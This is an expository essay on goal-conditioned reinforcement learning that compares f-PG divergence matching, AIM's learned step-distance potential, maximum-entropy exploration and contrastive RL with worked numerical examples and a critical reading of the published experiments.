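Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the policy that minimizes such a divergence is optimal, meaning best under the sparse reward, whose expected return is p multiplied by a constant. This conclusion requires a slightly stronger condition than "never rises". For example, the function f(u) = max(½ − u, 0) is convex and zero at 1, but its divergence is zero for every policy that spends at least half its time at the goal. Total variation (1 − p), KL(p_g‖d_π) (−log p) and Jensen-Shannon all keep falling until p = 1, so they have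 exactly the same best policies as the sparse reward.

These three measures therefore introduce no shaping error, but a task error in the point goal carries over unchanged. So does the difficulty of learning. Agarwal and colleagues also work out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy reduces the divergence fastest. Up to a constant factor it is

(f′(p) − f′(∞)) × (gradient of p)

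The term in front is negative, so the agent reduces the divergence by raising p, as an ordinary algorithm would with the sparse reward. The agent estimates the gradient of p from sampled episodes, weighting each one in proportion to its visits to the goal. If no episode reaches the goal, the estimate is zero. Matching an exact point goal therefore gives the agent no more guidance than the sparse reward does.

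The guidance in f-PG comes from smoothing the goal. Agarwal and colleagues state that a smoothed point goal still produces the optimal policy, but in the corridor this depends on ε and on the length of the episode. In an episode of ten states with ε up to 0.1, the fastest policy has the lowest KL(d_π‖p_g). At ε = 0.1 the smoothed goal is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6), which the fastest policy matches exactly. At ε = 0.15 the goal leaves only 0.4 for cell 5, and an agent can match it exactly by spending longer in the first four cells.

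Longer episodes lower the limit. In an episode of 1,000 states, the fastest policy spends only four (0.4%) away from the goal. With ε = 0.01, the smoothed goal assigns 4% to states away from the goal. An agent that spends ten states in each of the first four cells, 40 in all, therefore has a divergence of zero and scores better than the fastest policy. The loss is small here, but the designer has to account for episode length when choosing ε, much as a reward designer has to choose the size of a bonus.

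### The reward inside a spread-out goal

The effect of smoothing is easier to understand after splitting KL(d_π‖p_g) into two parts. Since log(d_π/p_g) = log d_π − log p_g,

KL(d_π‖p_g) = Σ d_π(s) log d_π(s) − Σ d_π(s) log p_g(s) = −H(d_π) − E[log p_g]

The entropy of the visitation distribution, H(d_π) = −Σ d_π(s) log d_π(s), is zero if the agent stays in one state and log n if it divides its time evenly among n states. E[log p_g] is the average of log p_g(s) over the states the agent visits. Minimizing the divergence thus means maximizing E[log p_g] + H(d_π). In effect, the agent receives a reward of log p_g(s) at every step, plus a bonus for spreading its time over many states. Agarwal and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage for exploration.

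In the corridor with ε = 0.01, the implicit reward is −0.041 per step in cell 5 and −4.605 per step in any other cell. Staying in cell 1 and wandering over four cells therefore receive the same reward per step. Their values in the table differ by 4.605 − 3.219 = 1.386 only because wandering over four cells adds an entropy bonus of log 4. This difference stays the same however small ε is.

The bonus rewards variety in states, not in actions. Many standard algorithms add a bonus for choosing actions at random, but random actions often cancel out. In a corridor, an agent that steps left or right with equal probability spends most of its time near where it began. To raise H(d_π), it has to spend more of its time in other parts of the corridor.

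The entropy bonus is part of the objective, so it remains after the agent has found the goal. For example, suppose a world has three states, the agent can divide its time among them in any way, and p_g = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), with the first state as the goal. The divergence is zero only when d_π equals p_g, so the best policy spends 10% of its time away from the goal. An agent that never leaves the goal does worse, with a divergence of log(1/0.9), or 0.105. Never leaving would be best under the sparse reward, or under the reward log p_g without the bonus. With the bonus, leaving the goal 10% of the time lowers the average reward by 0.289 but adds 0.394 in entropy.

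Under this objective, the two small probabilities are shares of time that the agent should spend in those states, whether the designer meant them as a tolerance for error ("either of these states would be acceptable too") or just as a device to keep the divergence finite. The same is true of every divergence that is zero only for a perfect match, whenever the agent can match the goal exactly. Another such divergence is χ², with f(u) = ½(u − 1)². Its f′(∞) is infinite, so the equivalence with the sparse reward does not apply to it either. Agarwal and colleagues argue that χ² has the same effect as KL(d_π‖p_g) because it bounds that divergence from above, up to a constant. That argument is loose, since a policy that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the quantity it bounds.

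In continuous spaces a designer may prefer a bell-shaped goal to a single point. A Gaussian goal with centre g and width σ has

log p_g(s) = −‖s − g‖²/(2σ²) + constant

where ‖s − g‖ is the straight-line distance to the centre. The implicit reward is then minus the squared distance to the goal, one of the commonest shaping rewards in robotics. Agarwal and colleagues derive this result themselves, and show that a Laplacian goal, which has a sharper peak, gives a reward based on plain distance. They see it as common ground between shaping and goal matching. It also undercuts the idea that the method circumvents rewards. A designer who writes down a Gaussian goal and minimizes KL(d_π‖p_g) has written a distance reward in different notation, and the width σ sets how strongly it counts against the entropy bonus. Halving σ makes the reward term four times as large.

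A familiar weakness of distance rewards is that they can favour staying near the goal over reaching it. Suppose the agent is 2 m from the goal, behind a wall, and the way round takes eight steps at a distance of 4 m. With a squared-distance penalty, going round adds up to 8 × 16 = 128, while staying put for a 20-step episode adds up to 20 × 4 = 80. Staying therefore scores better, although the detour would leave 12 steps at the goal. The entropy bonus favours the detour, but if the Gaussian is narrow, the bonus is too small to reverse the result. This has the same form as a shaping error, even though the designer added no shaping reward. Whether it counts as one depends on the designer's aim. If the aim was for the agent to be at g, it does, because the Gaussian was guidance that changed the best policy.

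The designer also doesn't have to know whether the agent can match the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues specified target distributions by hand, using a short script to generate lines and points in three-dimensional space, and trained a simulated arm to match them by minimizing KL(d_π‖p_g). The arm traced a wave on an imaginary cylinder and partly learned a pushing task, without a hand-written reward or demonstrations. They acknowledge that it pushed far worse than standard algorithms trained with the task's own reward. When the agent cannot match a target exactly, as with any single-point target when it starts elsewhere, the choice of divergence determines which compromise it makes.

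### What a fixed reward cannot express

So far, apart from the entropy bonus, goal matching has reproduced rewards that a designer could have written directly. The bonus lets the designer specify an objective that a fixed reward cannot express. Rewards in reinforcement learning are usually Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Suppose a patrol robot should spend half its time in each of two rooms, A and B, and receives a reward of a for each step in A and b for each step in B. If x is its share of time in A, its average reward is xa + (1 − x)b. This is linear in x, so the best policy is to stay in A if a is larger and in B if b is larger. If a and b are equal, every division of time is equally good, including never visiting B. No choice of a and b therefore makes an even split better than the alternatives. Minimizing KL(d_π‖p_g) with a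 goal distribution of (½, ½) makes the even split the unique best, because the divergence is 0 at x = ½ and rises to 0.693 at either extreme.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies. Expected return is linear in the visitation distribution d_π, and for any fixed reward at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. But some objectives that are nonlinear in d_π, such as maximum entropy, can have only random policies as their optimum.

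A reward for actions can come closer. If the designer rewards the robot for walking through the door between the rooms, it will go back and forth constantly and divide its time about evenly. But a robot that spends an hour in A and then an hour in B would earn much less reward, even though the designer would be happy with that behavior too.

A goal distribution also cannot express every requirement, because the visitation distribution is an average over episodes. If the robot starts each night in a hallway, picks one of two rooms by coin toss and stays there until morning, its expected share of time is one half in each room. This matches the goal exactly but leaves one room unguarded every night. A reward function could rule this out if the state included the time already spent in each room. The behavior that a reward or a goal can specify therefore depends heavily on what the designer includes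 in the state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known proof that some tasks have no Markov reward, and Agarwal and colleagues cite this result as a limitation of rewards. Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and for each kind they find tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one example, the agent passes through two states that offer the same two actions, and it should take a different action in each. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal too.

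Their proof supports goal matching less than the citation suggests. The two-action task concerns which actions the agent takes, and a goal distribution over states cannot express it if the actions lead to the same states. Another of their tasks is to keep moving in any one direction across a grid. Always going left and always going up produce different visitation distributions, and no single goal distribution matches both. One of the counterexamples is also rather artificial, because it requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses it.

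Tasks that no Markov reward can express also arise outside contrived cases. For each setting, Abel and colleagues randomly drew 200 sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal.

Zahavy and colleagues show that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can optimize an objective that no fixed reward can express, if the reward keeps changing in response to the agent's past behaviour. The agent still maximizes a reward at each stage of training. For KL(d_π‖p_g), a suitable reward is log(p_g(s)/d(s)), where d is the average visitation so far. If the patrol robot has spent 60% of its time in A, the next reward is log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 in A and log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 in B. The robot moves to B until it has spent more than half its total time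 there, and then A has the higher reward. Their method guarantees that the average over all the policies approaches the goal, but the final policy may still favour one room.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the similar signal in f-PG should not be called a reward, because it depends on the policy and the algorithm uses it only to weight updates instead of maximizing it. This technical distinction is fair, but it matters little to a designer who wants to know what the agent will do. Some number still makes one state more attractive than another, whether it comes from a reward function or a ratio of two distributions.

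The averaging in Zahavy and colleagues' guarantee is necessary because a mixture of two policies is different from a policy halfway between them. In a six-state example from *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), two policies each spread the agent evenly over the same three states, but a policy whose action probabilities lie halfway between theirs does not, so its state distribution has lower entropy. An algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, as f-PG does, therefore has no general guarantee of finding the best match. Local optima are less of a problem when the algorithm optimizes the distribution directly. According to *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023), the average reward with entropy bonuses is a concave function of the share of time spent on each state-action pair, so every local optimum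 is also a global one.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by which orderings of policies each can express. Some can express everything that the others can, but the researchers suspect that none of these is practical to optimize in general. Among the more practical ones, they often found pairs in which each could express a task that the other could not. Goal matching fits this pattern, since it can specify proportions of time that no fixed reward singles out, but it ignores order and differences between episodes. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this advantage, and they leave goals with several separate peaks, such as the two rooms, to future work.

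## Exploring by density estimates before the goal is reached

An agent that has not yet reached its goal needs some other reason to change its behaviour. An exact point goal supplies none, because the estimated gradient stays at zero until an episode reaches the goal. A smoothed goal does supply one. While the agent visits only non-goal states, log p_g(s) equals log ε wherever it goes, so

KL(d_π‖p_g) = −H(d_π) − log ε

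The last term is a constant, so the agent can reduce the divergence only by raising the entropy of its visits. It spreads its time more and more evenly over the states within reach, and in doing so it may come across the goal. Nothing in this formula depends on where the goal is. (A Gaussian goal is different, since its implicit reward rises as the agent gets closer in a straight line.)

### One round of f-PG

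Agarwal and colleagues train a policy that receives the goal as an extra input, so that one policy can serve many goals. A round of training has five steps:

1. Sample a goal and set p_g.
2. Run the current policy for one episode and record the states it visits.
3. Fit a kernel density estimate to those states. This places a small bump on each visited state and adds the bumps together, which gives an estimate of d_π even when no state occurs twice.
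4. Calculate f′(d_π(s)/p_g(s)) for every state in the episode and store it as a weight.
5. After several episodes, adjust the policy in a series of small steps, then throw the data away and start again.

The weight f′ is the slope of the divergence. If the agent spends slightly more of its time in state s, the divergence changes by f′(d_π(s)/p_g(s)) times the increase, so the agent should visit states with a low f′ more often. It can only do this through its actions. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

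E[ (Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t)) × (Σ f′(d_π(s_t)/p_g(s_t))) ]

Both sums run over the steps of one episode, and E is the average over episodes. The sum on the left is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. f-PG moves against the gradient, so it makes episodes with a high total weight less likely and those with a low total more likely.

Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor divides its time as (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05, 0) and has never reached the goal in cell 5. With ε = 0.01 and KL(d_π‖p_g), for which f′(u) = 1 + log u, the weight is 4.91 in cell 1 and 2.61 in cell 4. An episode of ten states spent entirely in cell 1 has a total weight of 49.1. An episode of the same length that walks to cell 4 and waits there has a lower total, 31.3, so the update favours it. The agent then visits cell 4, one step from the goal, more often.

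The weight is low at the goal and in rarely visited states, as Agarwal and colleagues state on their conference poster. Parts of the paper use the opposite sign and describe the signal as highest at the goal, which is correct for −f′.

The formula holds only for episodes from the current policy, so an exact version would need new data after every gradient step. f-PG instead reuses each batch with a technique from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard on-policy algorithm. It multiplies each weight by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 to discourage large changes. The density estimate still describes the old policy, which biases the gradient, but only slightly if the two policies stay close. To reduce noise, f-PG also weights each action only by what happens from that step on, and discounts later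 steps.

Two details of f-PG affect how it explores. As published, it fits the density to one episode at a time, and one episode is a poor sample of a policy's average behaviour. An agent that searches the left half of a maze in some episodes and the right half in others covers the whole maze, but the density for each episode covers only half. f-PG also keeps no record of earlier policies, so a region the agent has searched and left becomes attractive again.

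### Divergences with the guarantee push least

The choice of divergence affects how strongly f-PG drives the agent away from familiar states. The table compares three non-goal states, in which the agent spends 50%, 5% and 0.1% of its time. With ε = 0.01, the ratios d_π/p_g are 50, 5 and 0.1. The last column shows whether each divergence has the same best policies as the sparse reward when the goal is an exact point.

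| Divergence | f′ at share 0.5 | f′ at share 0.05 | Gap between these | f′ at share 0.001 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 49 | 4 | 45 | −0.9 | No |
| KL(d_π‖p_g) | 4.91 | 2.61 | 2.30 | −1.30 | No |
| KL(p_g‖d_π) | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0.18 | −10 | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.16 | −1.70 | Yes |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Yes |

(The Jensen-Shannon values use the function f listed by Agarwal and colleagues, which is twice the standard one.)

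The guarantee requires f′(∞) to be finite, so f′ levels off as the ratio grows, and this also makes the push weak. When ε is small, every familiar state has a large ratio and therefore a weight close to that limit, which gives the agent little reason to prefer one familiar state to another. Reducing ε to 0.001 shrinks the gap for KL(p_g‖d_π) from 0.18 to 0.018. The gap stays at log 10 (2.30) for KL(d_π‖p_g) and grows to 450 for χ².

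The raw gaps exaggerate the contrast, because multiplying every weight by ten has the same effect as taking steps ten times as large. It is fairer to compare the push away from crowded states with the pull of the goal. Suppose the agent has just discovered the goal, where p_g is 0.96, and spends 1% of its time there. Under KL(d_π‖p_g), f′ is 6.2 lower at the goal than in the state with a 5% share, about 2.7 times the gap in the table. This ratio is about 27 for Jensen-Shannon and over 500 for KL(p_g‖d_π). Under χ² it is only one ninth, so the agent has far more to gain from leaving a crowded state than from going to the goal.

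The divergences with the guarantee do respond to very rare states. At a share of 0.001, f′ for KL(p_g‖d_π) is −10, which is a strong signal to return. But the agent must first reach such a state by chance, and the states along the way have nearly equal weights.

Agarwal and colleagues tried several divergences in three simulated mazes, and the results broadly agree with this calculation. KL(d_π‖p_g) did best and χ² came second, although neither has the guarantee. They attribute this ranking to how much exploration the larger mazes require. χ² encourages exploration most strongly, but it may have come second because it gives the policy only a weak incentive to reach the goal. They did not test that explanation.

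They also mapped the weights for a simulated two-joint arm as it learned to reach a fixed point. All four divergences they plotted (both directions of KL, Jensen-Shannon and χ²) drew the arm towards the goal, and KL(d_π‖p_g) and χ² pushed it most clearly towards unexplored positions. The values ranged from about −10 to 5 for KL(d_π‖p_g) and from about −600 to −50 for χ², and they generally shrank during training.

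### A potential measured in steps

AIM, the Wasserstein method that Agarwal and colleagues use for comparison, guides the agent toward the goal instead of spreading out its exploration. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AIM, defines the distance from a state to the goal as the average number of steps the current policy takes to get there. Unlike straight-line distance, this includes the steps needed to get around a wall between the state and the goal.

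Measuring step distances directly is as hard as working out the value of a policy, so AIM learns a potential Φ(s) instead. Training raises Φ at the goal and lowers it in the states the agent visits, but penalizes any change in Φ of more than 1 in a single step. The quantity to minimize is

average Φ over visited states − Φ(goal) + λ × average of max(|Φ(s) − Φ(s′)| − 1, 0)²

where s′ is the state after s and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a path to the goal has n steps, Φ can rise by at most about n along it, and training pushes the rise up to that limit. For an agent that walks straight down the corridor, Φ could settle at 0 in the goal cell and −1, −2, −3 and −4 in the cells before it, which are the step distances with a minus sign.

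The agent then receives Φ(s′) minus the highest value of Φ as its reward, so the reward is never positive. AIM retrains the potential as the agent improves and visits new states. The agent still trains on a shaping reward, but AIM learns it from the goal, so the designer does not have to write one.

Before the agent has reached the goal, no recorded step connects the states it has visited to the goal, so the penalty does not directly limit how much Φ rises between them. Φ still slopes up towards the goal's coordinates, probably because a neural network's output tends to change smoothly between nearby inputs. When a wall is in the way, the agent keeps ending up in front of it, and training lowers Φ there, which makes other routes more attractive. Durugkar and colleagues compare this to A*, a search method that starts with an optimistic guess of the remaining distance and corrects it as it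 searches.

Researchers disagree about how much AIM depends on coverage, the overlap between the states the agent already visits and the goal states. Durugkar and colleagues write that the agent need not have already reached the goal through random exploration. Agarwal and colleagues, who include two of AIM's designers, Durugkar and Stone, object that AIM makes a restrictive assumption about coverage, especially around the goal. The mathematics supports the objection, because the proof that the penalty yields a valid distance assumes a policy that is certain to reach the goal, and the training data should ideally include every state. In practice, AIM uses recent episodes and relabels them so that states the agent reached count as goals. Some of the experiments show that this can work without coverage, but the proof does not apply in those cases.

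One of those experiments used a 10-by-10 grid where the goal was inside a room and the agent had to go around the wall to find the doorway. The agent learned to reach the goal within 100 updates with AIM, but not with the sparse reward. Four other rewards also failed, even with up to five times as much experience. They included the straight-line distance to the goal and a reward for avoiding surprise, which kept the agent near its starting point. AIM also worked when wind in part of the grid made upward moves succeed only 60% of the time.

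Durugkar and colleagues then tested AIM on four tasks with a simulated robot arm (reaching, pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing), combining it with the hindsight relabelling of Andrychowicz and colleagues. They trained each method six times and tested each run on 100 episodes. Compared with the sparse reward plus relabelling, AIM multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 in sliding, 24 in reaching, 27 in picking and placing, and 129 in pushing. The AIM agents made twice as many updates per step of experience, which may explain part of the gain.

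A reward based on the true distance is close to ideal in these tasks. Durugkar and colleagues write that AIM came close to this reward in three of the four tasks, but their table supports this only for a version of AIM that also received the sparse reward. On its own, AIM did significantly worse than the distance reward in reaching and in picking and placing. It matched the distance reward in sliding, where the arm strikes a puck once and cannot control it afterwards. Learning with the sparse reward also followed a similar course in that task.

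AIM can also change which policy is best even if the goal is correct. Durugkar and colleagues prove that AIM agrees with the sparse reward when actions have predictable results, but when chance plays a part, AIM favours reliable routes. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps and another takes 5 or 15 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9 and an episode that ends at the goal, the sparse reward is worth 0.9^10 = 0.349 on the reliable route and (0.9^5 + 0.9^15)/2 = 0.398 on the risky one, so the risky route is better. The discounted Wasserstein distance is lower for the reliable route (4.14 against 4.58), so that route is better under AIM. Many designers would also prefer the reliable route, but they did not express that preference when they specified the goal.

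Durugkar and colleagues point out that they could have used potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the sparse reward without changing the best policy. They chose the simpler reward because it varied less.

### f-PG against learned rewards

Agarwal and colleagues first tested f-PG in a grid of the same design, with the goal in a room behind a wall. They compared it with AIM and with GAIL, an imitation-learning method that here trains a discriminator to judge how likely a state is to be the goal. AIM and GAIL ran on an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions, but f-PG had no such bonus.

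After 500 updates, f-PG had found the way around the wall with either direction of KL, as had AIM, but GAIL had not. With KL(d_π‖p_g), f-PG kept spreading its time over the grid, while with KL(p_g‖d_π) it settled on the route to the goal, as the theory predicts. The evidence is maps of where each agent spent its time, without success rates, but it shows that the weaker push to explore from KL(p_g‖d_π) can be enough in a small world.

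In the harder maze tasks, the agent is a point with a position and a velocity, and its actions are forces in two directions. There are three mazes (a small U-shaped one, a medium one and a large one), and every episode has a new start and goal. Agarwal and colleagues trained f-PG with KL(d_π‖p_g) and compared it with PPO, which received the sparse reward either alone or with one of several shaping rewards, four of which came from learned models (AIM, GAIL and two relatives of GAIL). They trained each method three times and averaged success rates over 100 test episodes.

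f-PG did well in all three mazes and better than its rivals in the medium and large ones. In the small maze, most of the shaping rewards did about as well as the sparse reward alone. In the larger mazes, many of them failed, and the sparse reward alone beat several of them. Starts and goals could be anywhere in the maze, so some episodes began close to the goal, and this probably helped the sparse reward. It also gave the methods with a discriminator the coverage they need.

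Agarwal and colleagues gave f-PG's own signal to PPO as a shaping reward, and PPO did poorly. The formula alone cannot explain the failure, because a fixed reward of −f′ has the same gradient as f-PG in a single update. PPO may have failed because it also received the sparse reward, or because it normally learns to predict future rewards, and those predictions go out of date when the reward changes with the policy. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it gives some support to the claim that the signal should not be used as an ordinary reward.

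Agarwal and colleagues moved the starting and goal regions of the mazes far apart so that the agent would not benefit from starting near the goal. They also added FetchReach, in which a robot arm moves its gripper to a given point. In these tests, f-PG had higher success rates than GAIL and AIM, and its results varied much less between runs. They conclude that methods with discriminators fail when the agent's states and the goal states hardly overlap.

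This is plausible for GAIL, whose discriminator gives little useful signal to an agent that has never been near the goal. The result for AIM is harder to interpret. AIM did well on the same reaching task in its designers' tests, which used relabelling and an algorithm that reuses old data, and Agarwal and colleagues do not mention using either. The difference in variability is also uncertain because each method had only three runs. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare f-PG with the sparse reward or with a general exploration bonus in these harder tests, so the results don't show how much of f-PG's success comes from goal matching and how much from spreading out.

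The maze results cannot show whether the failed shaping rewards were shaping errors or only made the right policy harder to learn. The AIM experiments provide a clearer case. Durugkar and colleagues tried FAIRL, an imitation-learning method from Ghasemipour and colleagues, on the four robot tasks, and it learned nothing. FAIRL's reward is positive near the target and an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so Durugkar and colleagues suspect that the agent stayed close by to keep collecting reward. When they shifted the reward to be always negative, FAIRL did about as well as AIM.

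If this explanation is right, FAIRL's learned reward contained a shaping error even though nobody wrote a shaping reward and the goal was correct. The designer of a learned reward still has to consider the reward's sign and the rule that ends an episode. This problem did not arise in f-PG's own tests because episodes ran for a fixed number of steps, even when the agent reached the goal early.

None of these tests measures task error, because success meant reaching whatever goal the agent had received.

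### The cost of spreading out

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* makes visiting all states evenly the only objective. Its algorithm keeps a mixture of policies and estimates d(s), the frequency with which the mixture visits each state s. It then trains a new policy on a reward of roughly −log d(s), which is high for rarely visited states, and adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight. Because the old policies stay in the mixture, the regions they explored still count as explored, unlike in f-PG.

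The paper proves an upper limit on the number of episodes needed in a world with |S| separate states and |A| actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

|S|²|A| / (α³(1−γ)²) + |S|³/α⁶

where α is how far the entropy may fall short of the maximum. Doubling the number of states multiplies the term on the left by four and the term on the right by eight. This is a worst case, and an agent may need far fewer episodes. But |S| itself grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state.

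This quickly becomes a problem in the paper's experiment with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 29 variables. Dividing each variable into 15 intervals would give about 10^34 cells, far too many to count the visits to each one. The researchers kept the robot's horizontal position and compressed the other 27 variables into five random combinations, which still left about 194 million cells. They estimated the density from 100,000 steps at a time, enough to visit at most 0.05% of the cells.

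The robot reached more distinct positions as the mixture grew. But compression can merge states whose differences matter, and the agent then gains nothing by telling them apart. For example, if "block in the gripper" and "block on the table" fall into the same cell, an entropy bonus does not encourage the agent to pick up the block.

f-PG uses kernel density estimates, which don't need a grid but have a similar weakness. As the number of variables rises, the recorded states lie further apart, so the estimate has to either smooth over larger regions or treat most of the space as empty. The f-PG experiments that report success rates involve only a point in a maze and a gripper that has to reach a position, and neither task requires moving an object.

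Even perfect density estimates would not make the search short. Suppose the state of the arm putting a block in a bin has seven variables: three for the gripper's position, one for how far it is open and three for the block's position. With 20 values each, there are 20^7 = 1.28 billion states. An agent that spent equal time in each state would need about 8.5 million episodes of 150 steps to expect one visit to a given goal state. If any of a thousand states met the goal, it would need about 8,500 episodes.

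Even in a small world, an agent that explores widely can fail to find the goal. One of the rewards Durugkar and colleagues tried in their grid of 100 cells was random network distillation, a general exploration bonus for states that a learned model does not yet predict well. The agent explored most of the larger room early in training, but it never reached the goal, and its visits then settled into a fixed pattern. On the robot tasks, the bonus sped up early learning in pushing, but it made picking and placing worse and prevented the arm from learning to slide the puck.

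## Exploring with a contrastive critic and a single goal

f-PG spreads the agent over many states and relies on one of them being the goal. Contrastive RL does not estimate how often the agent visits each state. It learns which states tend to follow which actions, and the policy then favours the actions most likely to lead to the goal. This should not work until the agent has reached the goal at least once, because until then its records contain no action that led there. Liu and colleagues at first expected poor results for this reason, but the method solved tasks on which random movement had never succeeded.

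### Telling true futures from random ones

The critic, the model that rates actions, consists of two neural networks. One turns a state s and an action a into a list of numbers, φ(s,a). The other turns a possible future state s_f into a list of the same length, ψ(s_f). These lists, called embeddings, have 64 numbers each in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The critic's score is their inner product, φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s_f), found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

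The training data are the agent's own episodes, successful or not. The algorithm picks a recorded state and action and jumps ahead by a random number of steps in the same episode. Short jumps are more likely than long ones, in the same proportions in which discounting favours early rewards over late ones. The state it lands on, s⁺, is the positive sample. The negative samples are states that followed other, randomly chosen actions. Training maximizes the InfoNCE objective, which is high when the critic scores the positive sample above the negative ones:

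log [ exp(φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s⁺)) / Σ exp(φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s_j)) ]

The sum runs over the positive sample and all the negative ones. Suppose there are three negative samples, each with a score of 0. If the positive sample has a score of 2, the fraction is 7.39/(7.39 + 3) = 0.71. If its score rises to 3, the fraction rises to 0.87.

Adding the same number to every score for one action leaves the fraction unchanged, so this objective alone does not make the scores of different actions comparable. To fix this, Liu and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps the sum in the denominator close to 1. Some later versions compare different actions for the same future state, which also solves the problem.

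With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score becomes

φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s_f) = log [ p(s_f | s,a) / p(s_f) ]

Here p(s_f | s,a) is the probability of landing on s_f after a random jump ahead from state s and action a, and p(s_f) is the average of that probability over all recorded states and actions. Suppose "block in the bin" makes up 2% of the states that follow closing the gripper on the block, 0.1% of those that follow knocking the block away, and 0.5% of future states overall. The scores are then log 4 = 1.39 for closing the gripper and log 0.2 = −1.61 for knocking the block away.

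The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal, with a bonus for varied actions. Since p(s_f) is the same for every action, the highest score goes to the action that was most often followed by the goal in past episodes. An accurate critic therefore trains the policy towards the same outcome as the sparse reward, without a hand-written shaping reward that could distort it.

In earlier work with contrastive RL, people supplied training goals that ranged from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues changed only how the agent collects data, by having it try to reach a single hard goal in every episode. They still updated the policy using many different goals, and success fell when they trained it on the hard goal alone.

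### Four tasks with one goal each

Liu and colleagues tested this method on three simulated robot-arm tasks and one maze, with five training runs per task. A random policy never succeeded on the arm tasks and also failed in the maze over 40 million steps.

| Task | Goal state | Random episodes, all without success | Average episodes to the first success with contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | The lid lies on the box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
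| Bin | The block is in the other bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg | The peg is in a narrow hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral | A point has moved through a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

If a policy fails 600,000 times in a row, its chance of success per episode is below 1 in 200,000, with 95% confidence. Random search would then need more than 200,000 episodes on average to succeed once, at least 12 times as many as the agent needed for the peg.

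An episode counted as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal in at least one step, even though the objective is to spend as much time as possible at the goal. The success figures therefore show that the agent found the goal, but they are weaker evidence of how well it maximized the objective.

In all three arm tasks, the agent learned to move the gripper, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. Along the way, it also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. As its success rate rose, it moved the object to fewer new positions. Most exploration methods control this shift from exploration to repetition with a schedule that the designer has to tune, but here nobody had programmed it.

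The agent trained with a single hard goal did considerably better on all four tasks than one trained on a human-designed mixture of easy, medium and hard goals. It also did better in three of four tests in which the researchers moved the lid or the peg by up to 5 cm along each axis, either at the start of an episode or partway through. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it had seen a wider range of states during training.

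Different runs also found different solutions. In the bin task, one agent pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across. Another usually lifted the block and dropped it gently, and a third chose between the two methods according to where the block started. All three satisfied the goal because it specified only the final arrangement, but a designer with a fragile block would also have cared how the agent moved it.

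### Against a hand-written dense reward

Liu and colleagues also trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, on a dense reward, which gives feedback at nearly every step. For the arm they used the hand-written reward from Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated arm tasks, and for the maze they used a reward based on the distance to the goal. SAC rarely reached the goal with these rewards and did no better with the sparse reward, even with the hindsight relabelling of Andrychowicz and colleagues. RIS, a method that proposes its own intermediate goals, succeeded only in the maze, the simplest of the four tasks.

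This is the most direct evidence so far that an agent can do better with a goal than with a hand-written shaping reward. However, Liu and colleagues mention that other researchers had already solved these tasks with dense rewards. Contrastive RL learned where SAC did not under the same conditions, but the dense rewards might have worked with a different algorithm or longer training.

It also leaves open whether the dense rewards were misspecified. To check that SAC was working, Liu and colleagues plotted its reward, which rose during training while the arm still rarely succeeded. A shaping error would produce this pattern, because the arm could be collecting reward for something other than finishing the task. Slow learning would also produce it, since an arm that has learned to approach the block but not to lift it earns more than before. Telling these apart would require checking whether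 a successful arm earns more under the dense reward than the trained one did, which they do not report.

Nor could they explain why their own method explored so well. They did find that the form of the critic matters. When they replaced the two embeddings with a single network that takes in the state, action and goal together, exploration from a single goal was no longer effective. (They had to use smaller batches of data for both versions in this test.)

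### The reward inside the critic

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They prove two theorems about a version of the method in which every embedding has length 1. The first identifies an implicit reward. It assumes that training makes the embedding of a state and action equal to the average embedding of the states that follow:

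φ(s,a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

Taking the inner product with the goal's embedding ψ(g) on both sides, and writing out the discounted average over future steps, gives

φ(s,a)ᵀψ(g) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t E[ψ(s_t)ᵀψ(g)]

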